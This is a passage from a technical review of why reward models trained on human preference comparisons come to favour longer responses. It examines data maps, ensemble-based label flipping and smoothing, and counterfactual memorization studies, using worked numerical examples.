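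Defining easy comparisons by the model's own scores adds to the problem. Once a model relies on length, many comparisons become easy because the longer response won. High length agreement among easy comparisons can therefore be both a cause and an effect of the bias.

The timing of the measurements makes it harder to tell these apart. The models with length correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 had trained for only one or two epochs, so the bias had appeared by then. But the maps average the second to fifth epochs and leave out the first, when easy comparisons have most of their influence.

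The plots also can't separate length from features that tend to accompany it. A model that scored responses by their amount of detail would usually rank the longer one higher, whether or not it was labeled as better, so its map would look much like that of a model that scored by length.

By the end of training, the model had seen each misranked comparison five times with a label favouring the shorter response, and it still scored the longer one much higher. The gradient weight of these comparisons stays near 1, so they keep pushing against the preference for length about as hard as the loss allows. Something else must outweigh them, perhaps the easy comparisons, a slight lean towards length among the many comparisons with a score gap near zero, or a preference that the language model already had.

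### Experiments that could identify the cause

Checkpoints from the first epoch would show when the preference for length appears. One epoch on WebGPT takes thousands of updates, and Swayamdipta and colleagues note that researchers can record training dynamics by step as well as by epoch. At each checkpoint, researchers could measure the length correlation on a fixed set of responses and calculate how strongly each group of comparisons raises or lowers it.

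The groups would have to be defined without using the model under study, to avoid the same circularity. They could be based on rater agreement or on the confidence of a separate reward model trained only on pairs of equally long responses. Even then, checkpoints would show only which comparisons were increasing the bias at a given point in training, and other comparisons might have produced the same bias a little later.

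Retraining without the easy comparisons tests for that, but it needs a control, because dropping them also lowers the length agreement of the remaining data. In the worked example, dropping them leaves 416 comparisons that the longer response won and 384 that the shorter one won. A fair control would instead drop 180 longer winners and 20 shorter winners from the ambiguous comparisons, which leaves the same totals. A length-only model would end at a length weight of 0.08 in both cases. If a real reward model lost more of its length correlation without the easy comparisons than in the control, then being easy would matter in itself. Singhal and colleagues retrained on subsets chosen by confidence, with mixed results, but they report no such control.

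### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 maps on reward models from 2025 or 2026. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) mentions only one other mapping of preference data and points out that neither project measured memorization. A related method, *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), looks for comparisons whose responses are consistently high in quality rather than tracking a reward model's confidence. The evidence for the slope therefore still comes from reward models built on LLaMA-7B.

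The imbalance in the labels also appears in other preference datasets. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 estimate in which a language model judged comparisons by a principle that favours length. Its choices matched 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots, and 57.7% in PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations. Both figures are within the range found in the three older datasets.

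Reward models have changed more. Some of the newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested scored correct answers lower for being wordy. If a model's scores fall with length in general, the reasoning above implies that its plot would slope downwards. But Verhoeven and colleagues still found that reward models built on Llama-3.2-1B favoured longer responses in comparisons they had not trained on.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measures a reward model's reliance on shortcuts during training. It alters responses without changing their meaning, then tracks how far the reward difference moves and whether the ranking flips. This tests the current model's reliance on surface features more directly than a correlation does. However, if a comparison is sensitive to these changes, the model is using a shortcut that it may have learned elsewhere.

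The closest study to the missing test is *Patterning in Practice* (2026). Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how much each of 74,508 training comparisons contributes to a reward model's style bias, then reweighted the comparisons and retrained the model. They built the model on Gemma 2 9B and took the comparisons from Skywork, a public collection.

They measured style bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark with correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the incorrect one does on the Hard split, and the styles match on the Normal split. Before the intervention, the reward model scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard, so style often outweighed correctness.

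To estimate the influence of a comparison, Wang and colleagues sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model. They then calculated

$$-\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\; \ell_i - L),$$

where $\phi$ is a version's loss on one of the benchmark's splits, $\ell_i$ its loss on comparison $i$ and $L$ its average loss on the training data. A negative value means that giving the comparison more weight should lower the loss on that split. From these values they computed the smallest set of weight changes that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard.

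Retraining with the new weights raised accuracy on Hard by 14.2 points, to 56.6%. Accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0 points, and overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers used the same benchmark to guide the intervention and to measure its success, so the gain may not be as large on other tests. On RewardBench 2, which they also consulted when choosing their settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

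Wang and colleagues retrained the model, so their result is evidence about causes, unlike the 2023 slope. It also suggests that a comparison's influence depends on more than its length gap. The weights had a correlation of only −0.23 with length difference (words in the preferred response minus words in the rejected one), which accounts for about 5% of their variation. When the researchers set the weights by length alone, the model overshot, becoming more accurate on Hard than on Easy, and lost much more accuracy on RewardBench 2. A target with separate goals for five kinds of prompt produced weights almost unrelated to length and still added 10.2 points on Hard.

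In 2,112 comparisons, the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The method cut their average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and the new model became much worse at preferring detailed, helpful answers to safe requests. Wang and colleagues then restored these comparisons to full weight and trained again. This reversed about two-thirds of the decline, and the gain on Hard, 14.6 points, was as large as before. The model was therefore learning something useful from some of the comparisons most strongly aligned with length, and the style bias could be reduced without down-weighting them.

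Wang and colleagues did not sort comparisons by confidence, so their results don't show whether easy or ambiguous ones are responsible. One finding suggests the easy ones may be. In part of the Skywork collection, the preferred response comes from a model trained to follow instructions and the rejected one from a model without that training. The difference in quality should make most of these comparisons easy. They mostly lowered the loss on RM-Bench, but they tended to help more on Easy than on Normal or Hard, so the more detailed target gave them less weight. If they are easy, the model learned about quality and style from them at once, much as it did from the easy comparisons in the worked example.

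## Ten reward models vote on the strength of each comparison

A single reward model may misrank a comparison by accident, for instance because of the order of its training data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, tried to average out such errors by training ten reward models. They are a different group from Wang, Donoway and Murfet. Their project page, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), lists an earlier version from January 2024, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*.

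### Estimating preference strength

All ten models started from Llama-2-7B and trained on the same comparisons in different random orders. Most of the experiments used HH-RLHF, about 170,000 comparisons that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. The researchers held back a tenth of it for validation. A comparison's estimated preference strength, $s$, is the mean of its ten reward differences, and its spread is their standard deviation. A data map uses the same two statistics, but computes them across epochs instead of models.

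The strength was below zero for about 25% of the HH-RLHF training comparisons, even though all ten models had trained on them, and for about 15% of the comparisons in a second dataset, of Reddit post summaries. Many other comparisons had a strength close to zero, as on the 2023 maps. Wang and colleagues call comparisons below zero incorrect, those near zero ambiguous and those well above zero strong, and give an example of each.

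| Their category | Request | Preferred response | Rejected response | Strength | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." (4 words) | A paragraph of study advice (97 words) | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Ambiguous | Help with an outdoor running routine | A question about the kind of running (8 words) | A question about the kind of program (9 words) | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
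| Strong | A singer's home address | A refusal (7 words) | An address, with a warning that it may be wrong (about 35 words) | 9.16 | 0.99 |

The average spread was largest among the weakest and strongest comparisons. Wang and colleagues interpret this as high uncertainty at the extremes, but a large spread, like high variability on the 2023 maps, does not always mean that the preferred response is in doubt. For the address request, strengths within one standard deviation of the mean run from 8.17 to 10.15, and all of them give the label a predicted probability above 0.999. For the running routine, the same calculation gives probabilities from 0.45 to 0.56, so the models probably differ on which response scores higher.

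### Agreement with GPT-4

To check whether weak comparisons have worse labels, the researchers asked GPT-4 to choose the better response for each comparison in the validation set. They sorted the comparisons by strength, divided them into groups of 500 and counted how often GPT-4 agreed with the original label. It agreed 16.4% of the time in the weakest group, 54.4% in the group closest to zero and 95.6% in the strongest.

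GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (93%), so a very negative strength is good evidence of a bad label. However, a group of 500 comparisons is only about 3% of the validation set. Near zero, GPT-4 agreed with barely more than half of the labels, so many comparisons with slightly negative strengths must be labelled correctly, and the 25% of comparisons below zero is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

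GPT-4 may also share the ensemble's preferences. The researchers told it to ignore length and randomized the order of the two responses, but random order only protects against a preference for whichever response comes first. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to choose more detailed responses. If GPT-4 and the ten models all prefer longer responses, they will agree against a label that favours the shorter one, even when the label is right. Wang and colleagues do not report how the agreement varies with length.

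### Retraining on tenths of the data

The researchers next sorted the HH-RLHF training set by strength, split it into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth. They measured accuracy on held-out comparisons with the original labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| Weakest fifth (each tenth separately) | Below chance |
| Next fifth (each tenth separately) | About 50% |
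| Remaining tenths | Above chance |
| Strongest tenth | Above chance, but not the best |

In another experiment, they started with the weakest comparisons and added progressively stronger ones. They needed a large amount of strong data to overcome the harm from the weakest comparisons.

A model trained on the weakest comparisons would score below chance even if their labels were random. If raters tossed a coin for some group of comparisons, the ensemble would still favour one response in each, and about half of the labels would contradict it. A new model trained only on the contradicting half would learn to reverse the ensemble's preferences. Since those preferences predict held-out labels better than chance, the new model would do worse than chance. The experiment therefore shows that the ensemble's preferences carry over to new comparisons. The claim that the weakest labels are mistakes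 depends on GPT-4's choices.

The result for the next fifth shows that training on comparisons with strength near zero does little to help a reward model predict the labels. It does not rule out that the model learns to prefer longer responses from them. If the longer response wins about half of the held-out comparisons, a model that always picks it will still score at chance. The researchers do not report length agreement for the held-out set.

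The result for the strongest tenth bears most directly on easy comparisons. Its training loss fell faster than any other tenth's and quickly approached zero, while the loss on held-out comparisons rose. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned surface patterns, which fits the 2020 finding that models learned less from the highest-confidence third of WinoGrande than from a random third. Length is an obvious candidate for such a pattern, but Wang and colleagues infer the patterns from the loss and accuracy curves and neither name them nor test for them. A model can also overfit by memorizing individual responses. Comparing this model's length correlation with that of a model trained on a random tenth would have been a more direct test.

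### Flipping and softening labels

The researchers tried two ways of correcting suspect labels. Label flipping swaps the preferred and rejected responses. Label smoothing replaces the hard label with a probability $q$ that it is right:

$$-q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

Ordinary training uses $q = 1$, and flipping the label uses $q = 0$. With any value in between, the loss is lowest at a finite reward difference, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. For $q = 0.8$ that is 1.39, so training on an easy comparison raises the reward difference only up to 1.39 and lowers it if it is higher. With a hard label of $q = 1$, the gradient shrinks as the difference grows but never reverses.

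They set the smoothing parameter to 0.8 for the strongest tenth of comparisons, and to 0.05 and 0.2 for the weakest. These values make sense only as the weight kept on the original label. Their formula instead defines the parameter as the weight on the *opposite* label, which at 0.8 would mostly reverse the strongest labels. If the original label keeps a weight of only 0.05 or 0.2, smoothing is close to flipping it.

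A third method, called label smoothing with adaptive margin (LSAM), sets $q = \sigma(s)$ separately for each comparison. Despite the name, its loss contains no separate margin term. The loss is lowest when the reward difference equals $s$, so the new model learns to reproduce the average reward difference of the ten old ones. When the strength is negative, $q$ is below one half, which reverses the label.

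When the model trained on only the strongest tenth of comparisons, a fixed $q$ of 0.8 slowed the fall in training loss and helped early on, but accuracy declined later. LSAM worked better. The researchers, again judging by accuracy, say that soft labels lead the model to learn more robust features. The worked example gives some reason to expect that soft labels also reduce reliance on length, since setting $q$ to 0.8 on its 200 easy comparisons lowers the length weight from 0.39 to 0.26.

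Flipping the labels on the weakest 20% of comparisons raised accuracy to about the level of normal data. This also follows from the selection argument, since the flipped labels match the ensemble's predictions.

Flipping the weakest tenth of comparisons or using LSAM also kept accuracy stable during training on the full dataset, whereas the ordinary reward model's accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps and then dropped considerably. Each step used 32 comparisons, and the training set has 151,000 according to the *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned*, so the decline began at about the time comparisons began to repeat.

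The ordinary model had the higher peak when measured against the original validation labels, but not against GPT-4's labels or only the labels on which the two agreed. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher peak to fitting noise. It could also mean that flipping made the reward model less like the human raters and more like GPT-4, whether in length preference or in some other way.

They then trained language models with the corrected reward models and had GPT-4-turbo compare their outputs with those of ordinary RLHF, on 100 prompts per test. On harmful prompts, flipping won 66 comparisons and lost 10, and LSAM won 69 and lost 7. On helpfulness prompts, flipping won 20 and lost 20, and LSAM won 24 and lost 16. All the reward models came from the end of the first epoch, so avoiding the later decline can't explain much of the gain on harmful prompts.

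### The adaptive margin

The researchers also tried making the loss margin equal to the preference strength. They print the loss, for a single comparison, as

$$-\bigl[\log \sigma(\Delta) - s\bigr].$$

Here the margin $s$ lies outside the sigmoid. Because $s$ is fixed for each comparison, it changes the loss value but not the gradient, so training would proceed as if the margin weren't there. The paper reports different results with the margin, so the formula is probably a misprint for the usual form, with $s$ inside the sigmoid.

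The gradient weight is then one half whenever the new model's reward difference matches the ensemble's. Compared with ordinary training, the margin would raise the weight of the address comparison (reward difference 9.16) from 0.0001 to 0.5 and lower the weight of the study comparison (−5.86) from 0.997 to 0.5. The margin shifts influence from comparisons the ensemble misranks to easy ones.

Adding the margin to every comparison improved accuracy on held-out data, though accuracy still declined late in training. On the tenth of the data with strengths near zero, the margin helped slightly and smoothing with $q = 0.7$ made almost no difference. In the tests of language models, the margin alone won 22 and lost 6 of the comparisons on harmful prompts, and won 21 and lost 21 on helpfulness prompts. On summaries of Reddit posts, it won 65 and lost 25, while flipping won 53 and lost 42. Flipping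 may have helped less there because the summarization data have fewer suspect labels.

### Preferences that all ten models share

Averaging the models removes the effects of training order, but not a preference they all learned from the same labels or inherited from Llama-2-7B. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves a general version of this for classifiers. Their consensus stays correct when they have many different biases, but fails where a majority share one. With two classes, label errors can create a shared bias if they are more likely in one direction than the other, but not if they are equally likely in both. Testing on held-out labels with the same imbalance in errors doesn't reveal the bias.

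The theorem isn't about reward models, but raters may well choose the longer response by mistake more often than the shorter one. If so, ten reward models trained on their labels could all inherit a preference for length. The spread across the models would stay small, and accuracy on held-out labels would look fine.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) tests five models that predict which of two responses is better, counting a synthetic judge's choices as correct. The models were wrong more often when they disagreed, but they also made some errors when they agreed closely. Their average prediction was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed least, and 59.4% of the time in the tenth where they disagreed most.

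*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that reward models trained on the same data disagree substantially, with an average variance above 4 in their scores for the same response. But some of this variance may not reflect different rankings, since adding a constant to all of one model's scores for a prompt could raise it without changing any ranking. The models could also all prefer length while disagreeing about much else.

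### What the corrections could do to length

The worked example covers the worst case, in which the ensemble has learned only length. All ten models would then misrank every comparison that the shorter response won, so the weakest tenth of comparisons would consist entirely of those.

| Change to the training | Fitted length weight | Predicted chance that the longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 59.6% |
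| LSAM on all 1,000 comparisons | 0.39 | 59.6% |
| Drop the weakest 100 | 0.67 | 66.2% |
| Smooth the weakest 100, with $q = 0.2$ | 0.74 | 67.6% |
| Adaptive margin on all 1,000 comparisons | 0.78 | 68.5% |
| Flip the weakest 100 | 0.83 | 69.6% |

Flipping turns 100 shorter winners into longer winners, giving $\ln(696/304) \approx 0.83$. LSAM copies the ensemble's length preference without strengthening it. The margin doubles the length weight because the new model must fit the labels after the ensemble's prediction is subtracted from its own.

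Real ensembles use other features too. Flipping a fraction $f$ of the data whose length agreement is $a$ raises overall length agreement by $f(1 - 2a)$. Flipping the weakest tenth would add 8 percentage points if the longer response won only 10% of those comparisons, the share invented for confident errors on WebGPT, and nothing if it won half of them.

The 2023 maps suggest that $a$ is low, since the shorter response had usually won the comparisons that those reward models misranked. Flipping labels therefore probably adds a length preference to HH-RLHF, but this is still an inference, because Wang and colleagues report neither length agreement by strength nor any reward model's correlation with length. In their "incorrect" example, the four-word response won, so flipping the label would add a longer winner to the data, which is consistent with the inference. Most people would surely agree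 that the longer response, which gives study advice, is better, so the correction is reasonable even though it favours length.

In the "strong" example, however, the ensemble scored the seven-word refusal 9.16 points above the much longer answer, so it cannot have been judging by length alone. HH-RLHF includes harmlessness data, and the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on such data had a negative length correlation. In the misranked harmlessness comparisons, the preferred response may be the longer one, and flipping those labels would then reduce length agreement.

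These experiments measured length only in the final language models' answers to Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended questions. Answers averaged 338 tokens with ordinary RLHF and were 5% to 14% longer with the corrected reward models: 356 tokens with the margin, 364 with flipping, 366 with both and 386 with LSAM. The longer answers had win rates of 52.0% to 55.3% against those from ordinary RLHF.

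Longer answers are only weak evidence that the reward models have a stronger length preference. A better reward model might favour fuller answers for legitimate reasons, and larger reward differences can push a language model further from its starting point. LSAM produced the longest answers even though it leaves the length weight unchanged in the example, so something besides the example's mechanism must affect answer length.

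The researchers have released the data needed to check the inference about flipping. The *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned* describes 151,000 training and 17,000 validation comparisons, with the text of both responses and every model's scores. Anyone could calculate length agreement for each tenth, and could do so separately for the helpfulness and harmlessness data after matching the comparisons to the original collection. GPT-4's choices on the validation set could also be used to check whether it agrees with the ensemble as often when the rejected response is shorter.

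## Which comparisons reward models memorize

The ten reward models in the previous experiment all trained on the same comparisons, so we can't tell from their scores what any one comparison contributed. Measuring that requires leaving comparisons out of training, which Verhoeven and colleagues did in a July 2026 paper on two collections of human preferences. They conclude that reward models memorize easy comparisons and apply simple rules such as "longer is better" too widely to comparisons they haven't seen. They did not test whether the memorization causes the length preference, and they use "easy" in a different sense from the one used in a data map.

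### Counterfactual memorization

A reward model has memorized a comparison if it ranks that comparison correctly only after training on it. To measure this, researchers train many models on different random subsets of the data. For each comparison, they average the probability σ(reward difference) that the models trained on it give to the preferred response. This is the seen probability. The unseen probability is the same average for the models that did not train on the comparison. Counterfactual memorization is the difference:

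$$\text{memorization} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta) \mid \text{trained with it}] - \mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta) \mid \text{trained without it}].$$

Suppose 20 of 25 models were trained on a comparison and give its preferred response an average probability of 0.90. The other five, which weren't trained on it, give that response probabilities of 0.30, 0.45, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.40, an average of 0.40. The memorization score is the difference between the two averages, 0.50. The table shows this invented comparison with two others.

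| Invented comparison | Seen probability | Unseen probability | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked correctly only after training on it | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Ranked correctly either way | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Misranked either way | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The bottom two have the same score for opposite reasons, so Verhoeven and colleagues plot the seen probability against the unseen one. They took this format from *Memorisation Cartography* (Dankers, Titov and Hupkes, 2023), which used it to map five million translation examples.

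Confidence over epochs describes only how well a model fits a comparison while training on it. The top two comparisons in the table could both have high confidence, so a data map might show both as easy, even though the model would have ranked only one of them correctly without seeing it. Dankers and colleagues use confidence as a predictor of memorization that takes little compute, not as a measure of it. In their early experiments, mean confidence over epochs and confidence in the last epoch were the training signals most closely related to the unseen and seen probabilities. They therefore included the last value minus the mean among their predictors. An example learned late has a high final value but a lower mean, which suggests that the model had to memorize it.

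### The data and the training runs

PRISM and COMMUNITY (the English-language part of the Community Alignment dataset) both contain conversations in which users chose between responses to their own prompts.

| | PRISM | COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 1,400, in 38 countries | About 770, in India and the United States |
| Source of responses | 21 models in the first turn, one model after that | One model throughout |
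| Responses per turn | Up to four, then two | Four |
| What users recorded | A score from 1 to 100 for each response | Their favourite |
| Comparisons | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Reward model accuracy | 63% | 69% |

Verhoeven and colleagues built the reward models on Llama-3.2-1B and trained only small added components, about 2% of all parameters. Earlier research suggests that this method leads to less memorization than full training. To study memorization, they trained for three epochs, although accuracy on held-out comparisons peaked after one, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY. Overfitting from repeated epochs may therefore contribute to all the results.

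Each of the 25 runs per dataset left out a fifth of the users and all their comparisons, so every comparison was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of five. Leaving out whole users stops a model from learning a person's tastes from their other choices, but it also means a score reflects the absence of a user's whole record, on average about 41 comparisons in PRISM and 178 in COMMUNITY. The researchers acknowledge this limitation but point out that scores vary much more within users than between them, which makes it unlikely that differences between users drive the results. This variation doesn't separate the effect of one comparison from that of the others in the same conversation.

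Twenty-five runs is few for this method. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, showed that training on random subsets lets the same runs be used to score every example, without retraining once per example. They used 2,000 runs for ImageNet, a large image collection, which by their formula guarantees a typical error below about 0.05, and 4,000 for smaller collections, which guarantees one below about 0.035. For 25 runs, the formula gives no useful guarantee. If the probabilities for a comparison had a standard deviation of 0.2 from run to run, its memorization score would have a standard error of 0.1, mostly from the five models that never saw the comparison. Averages over thousands of comparisons are much steadier than individual scores, and the paper's conclusions are based on averages.

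The model assigned high probabilities to most comparisons whether or not it had trained on them, and high memorization was rare. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model produced scores that correlated strongly with those from the larger set, with slightly more memorization.

### What predicts memorization

To find out what memorized comparisons have in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described each one by the differences between its two responses, using 84 features such as length, emotion, politeness and refusal. They also included the datasets' information about users, models and conversations. They then trained a small neural network to predict the seen probability, the unseen probability and the memorization score from these features, and used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction into contributions from individual features. The table gives the average size of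 these contributions for four groups of features. The values are not in units of probability, so only their relative sizes matter.

| Features | PRISM: seen | PRISM: unseen | PRISM: memorization | COMMUNITY: seen | COMMUNITY: unseen | COMMUNITY: memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Preference strength | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
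| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| User background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The features explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and about a third on COMMUNITY. Much of the rest could be noise from the small number of runs.

### Strong preferences

Verhoeven and colleagues call a comparison easy when people strongly preferred one response. They call the strength of that preference the "user margin". In PRISM, it is the difference between the scores a user gave the two responses. COMMUNITY has no scores, so they estimated the margin from how consistently different users chose the same response. Neither estimate uses the reward model's confidence.

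On PRISM, the seen probability rose steadily with preference strength, while the unseen probability barely changed except at the extremes. Strong preferences therefore had high memorization scores. The researchers consider this a misallocation, arguing that a good reward model would handle obvious comparisons with general rules and memorize only subtle or controversial ones. They suggest that the model widens the reward differences in comparisons it already ranks well because this is a safe way to lower the loss.

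That explanation fits poorly with the paper's own results. If the model already ranked strong preferences well, the probability it assigns to the preferred response on unseen comparisons should rise with preference strength too. Comparisons that the model already fits also contribute little to the gradient.

One more mundane explanation is that the training loss on PRISM included a margin of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the comparison's quartile of preference strength. The researchers print this margin with a plus sign, but they took the scheme from Llama 2, which subtracts it, as is usual. If the plus sign is a misprint, the loss pushed the model to give strong preferences wider reward differences than weak ones.

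The structure of PRISM's comparisons would have a similar effect even without the margin. About two-thirds of them come from first turns, where users scored up to four responses and the researchers trained on every pair. Suppose one model has learned the order of four such responses and gives each one 1 point more reward than the next one down, while another model hasn't seen them and can only guess.

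| Position in the user's ranking | Reward difference | Seen probability | Unseen probability | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Two places apart | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| First and last | 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Memorization rises with preference strength here only because reward differences add up along a ranking, without any extra fitting to the strong preferences.

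COMMUNITY had no loss margin, and its comparisons only pair the favourite with each of the other three responses. But when users disagree about the same two responses, a reward model that doesn't know who is asking can't fit both preferences. If users split evenly, the probabilities it gives to the two opposite labels average 0.5, however long it trains. Agreement among users removes this limit, so it raises the seen probability. These accounts are also untested, but the paper's data don't rule them out.

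An earlier result on ordinary language models seems to contradict the finding, but its measure of ease limits how high easy documents can score for memorization. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 models on each of three text collections and found that easy documents tended to have low memorization scores. Documents of intermediate difficulty had the highest scores, and the hardest had low scores because models failed on them even after training. The paper defines ease as the sum of seen and unseen accuracy. If that sum is $s$, memorization can be at most $2 - s$, so a document with a sum of 1.9 can't score above 0.1.

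The same limit applies to reward models. Many comparisons in Verhoeven and colleagues' maps have both probabilities near 1, so by this definition they are easy for the model and barely memorized. The paper found that models memorize comparisons that *people* find easy.

### Cues specific to a dataset

On PRISM, the best predictor of memorization was which models had written the two responses. The reward models were not given the names of the 21 models but could recognize their styles. They consistently scored some models higher than others, and their ranking was close to the users', with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. When a user preferred a response from a generally less popular model, the unseen probability dropped sharply but the seen probability dropped only moderately, which means the reward models had to memorize these exceptions.

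Verhoeven and colleagues treat model identity as an artefact of how the dataset was made, with no causal effect on preference. This may be too strict, because some models write better answers than others and users' scores reflect this, so a preference for a model's responses can be partly a preference for quality. Other evidence suggests that style also matters by itself. Fein and colleagues report a bias towards model-specific styles in five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art.

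In COMMUNITY, a single model wrote every response, and the dataset-specific cue was the users' education. Comparisons from users with at most a secondary education, about 22% of the total, had unusually high memorization. Nearly all of these users joined in a second round of recruitment meant to include more people with less education. The researchers found no difference in their English or their topics, and they conclude that the reward models memorized this trait through the users' prompts and preferences. However, the seen probability was also lower for this group, though by less than the unseen probability. These users' choices may simply have been harder to predict, in which case the models could fit them only by memorizing them.

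### Length

Length mattered more for unseen comparisons than for seen ones, the opposite of preference strength. On PRISM, the most influential length feature was the number of distinct words, which contributed 0.16 to the unseen probability and 0.07 to the seen probability. Models that had not trained on a comparison did better when the preferred response was longer. Training on the comparison helped most when the shorter response was preferred, so the comparisons that models memorized tended to be exceptions to the pattern of longer responses winning.

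A search that didn't start from a fixed list of features gave similar results. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks data into a small number of recurring features, on the differences between the two responses' embeddings. They then had GPT-5 describe each feature. On PRISM, comparisons with a high seen and a low unseen probability tended to have brief preferred responses, sometimes a single word. When both probabilities were high, the preferred responses tended to be long and compliant. The description "gives brief, non-elaborated responses" had a correlation of only 0.41 with the feature it describes, and the researchers call these results tentative.

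The evidence from COMMUNITY is much weaker. The correlation between the difference in token count and its contribution to memorization was −0.23, compared with −0.78 on PRISM. For sentence count, the correlation was +0.25, so models memorized slightly more when the response with more sentences had won. The paper's evidence for over-reliance on length comes mainly from PRISM, although the paper presents it as a general pattern.

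The paper also does not hold length fixed. Length is one of many features in the regression, which adjusts for the others only statistically. SHAP divides credit between features that occur together, as length and compliance often do. The reward models generalized well to preferred responses that complied with the request but memorized preferred refusals, which are usually short. A test with responses of equal length, or with edited versions of the same response, would better separate the effects of length and compliance.

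The word "overgeneralize" is also a problem. The length-only model from the worked example gives the longer response a 59.6% chance of winning because longer responses win 59.6% of the time. Suppose that this model can also memorize, and that several epochs raise the seen probability to 0.95 for every comparison.

| Which response won | Seen probability | Unseen probability | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
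| The longer one | 0.95 | 0.596 | 0.35 |
| The shorter one | 0.95 | 0.404 | 0.55 |

In the invented model, length affects only the unseen comparisons, and memorization is higher where the shorter response won. Verhoeven and colleagues found this pattern too, but the invented model gives length exactly as much weight as the labels justify. A legitimate feature such as correctness would produce the same pattern. To show that a reward model relies too much on length, researchers would have to compare its predictions with how often the longer response wins among unseen comparisons, and the paper doesn't report this. The models may well over-rely on length, as older ones did, but this result doesn't establish it.

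### Whether memorized comparisons cause the length preference

Unlike confidence, counterfactual memorization measures influence, but only the effect of training on a comparison on the model's accuracy on that same comparison. Feldman and Zhang define influence on other examples separately, as the change in accuracy on one example when another is left out of training. A preference for length affects responses the model has never seen, so it would have to come from this second kind of influence.

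Comparisons can teach a general preference as a group even when none of them has a noticeable memorization score. The length-only model, this time without any ability to memorize, is an example. Removing one of the 596 comparisons that the longer response won and retraining would change the predicted chance that the longer response wins from 59.60% to 59.56%, so that comparison's memorization score is 0.0004. The score for a comparison that the shorter response won is 0.0006. Yet removing all 200 easy comparisons together would lower the predicted chance to 52%.

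Memorized examples may even be poor at teaching a general rule. On ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images on which a model's accuracy depended strongly on a memorized training image, and for 1,298 of them only one training image had that much influence. The two images usually looked alike. If the same is true of preference data, training on a memorized comparison would mostly help with very similar comparisons, whereas a length preference affects responses on every subject.

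The 25 runs can't settle the matter because each left out a random fifth of users, so all the models trained on roughly the same proportion of strong preferences. Any difference in their reliance on length would reveal little about the effect of that proportion. Verhoeven and colleagues don't report whether length agreement is higher among strong preferences, or the length correlation of any of their reward models, so they don't connect their findings about strong preferences to those about length. They describe the results as associations and say that establishing causes would require controlled edits to a model's internal representations.

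Retraining without the comparisons in one region of the memorization map would test more directly what the memorized comparisons do. Dankers and colleagues did this for translation, removing the examples around each of 55 points on their map and training three models each time. Removing highly memorized examples generally harmed translation quality the most. Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet images with memorization scores of at least 0.3, which lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. These results make it risky to assume that memorized comparisons are useless, although neither study involved preferences.

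Verhoeven and colleagues suggest studying how the Bradley–Terry loss affects memorization and designing losses that favour memorizing weak preferences instead. They leave open whether their findings apply to DPO or to preferences labelled by AI. Nobody appears to have published a reply or a replication.

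## Comparisons on which human raters disagree

It is unclear whether reward models learn to prefer length from comparisons on which human raters disagree. When two responses are about equally good, raters may pick the one that looks more thorough at a glance. Or they may choose almost at random, in which case the model learns little from their labels, and training on them may even limit its preference for length.

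Suppose that developers add 1,000 comparisons between equally good responses to the original 1,000 in the worked example. If raters choose the longer response in half of the added comparisons, the length weight falls from 0.39 to $\ln(1096/904) \approx 0.19$. If they choose it in 70% of them, the weight rises to $\ln(1296/704) \approx 0.61$.

Raters can't have a very strong habit of choosing the longer response on low-agreement comparisons, because they would then agree with each other. They can have a moderate habit, since two raters who each independently choose the longer response 70% of the time disagree on 42% of comparisons.

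### What raters disagree about

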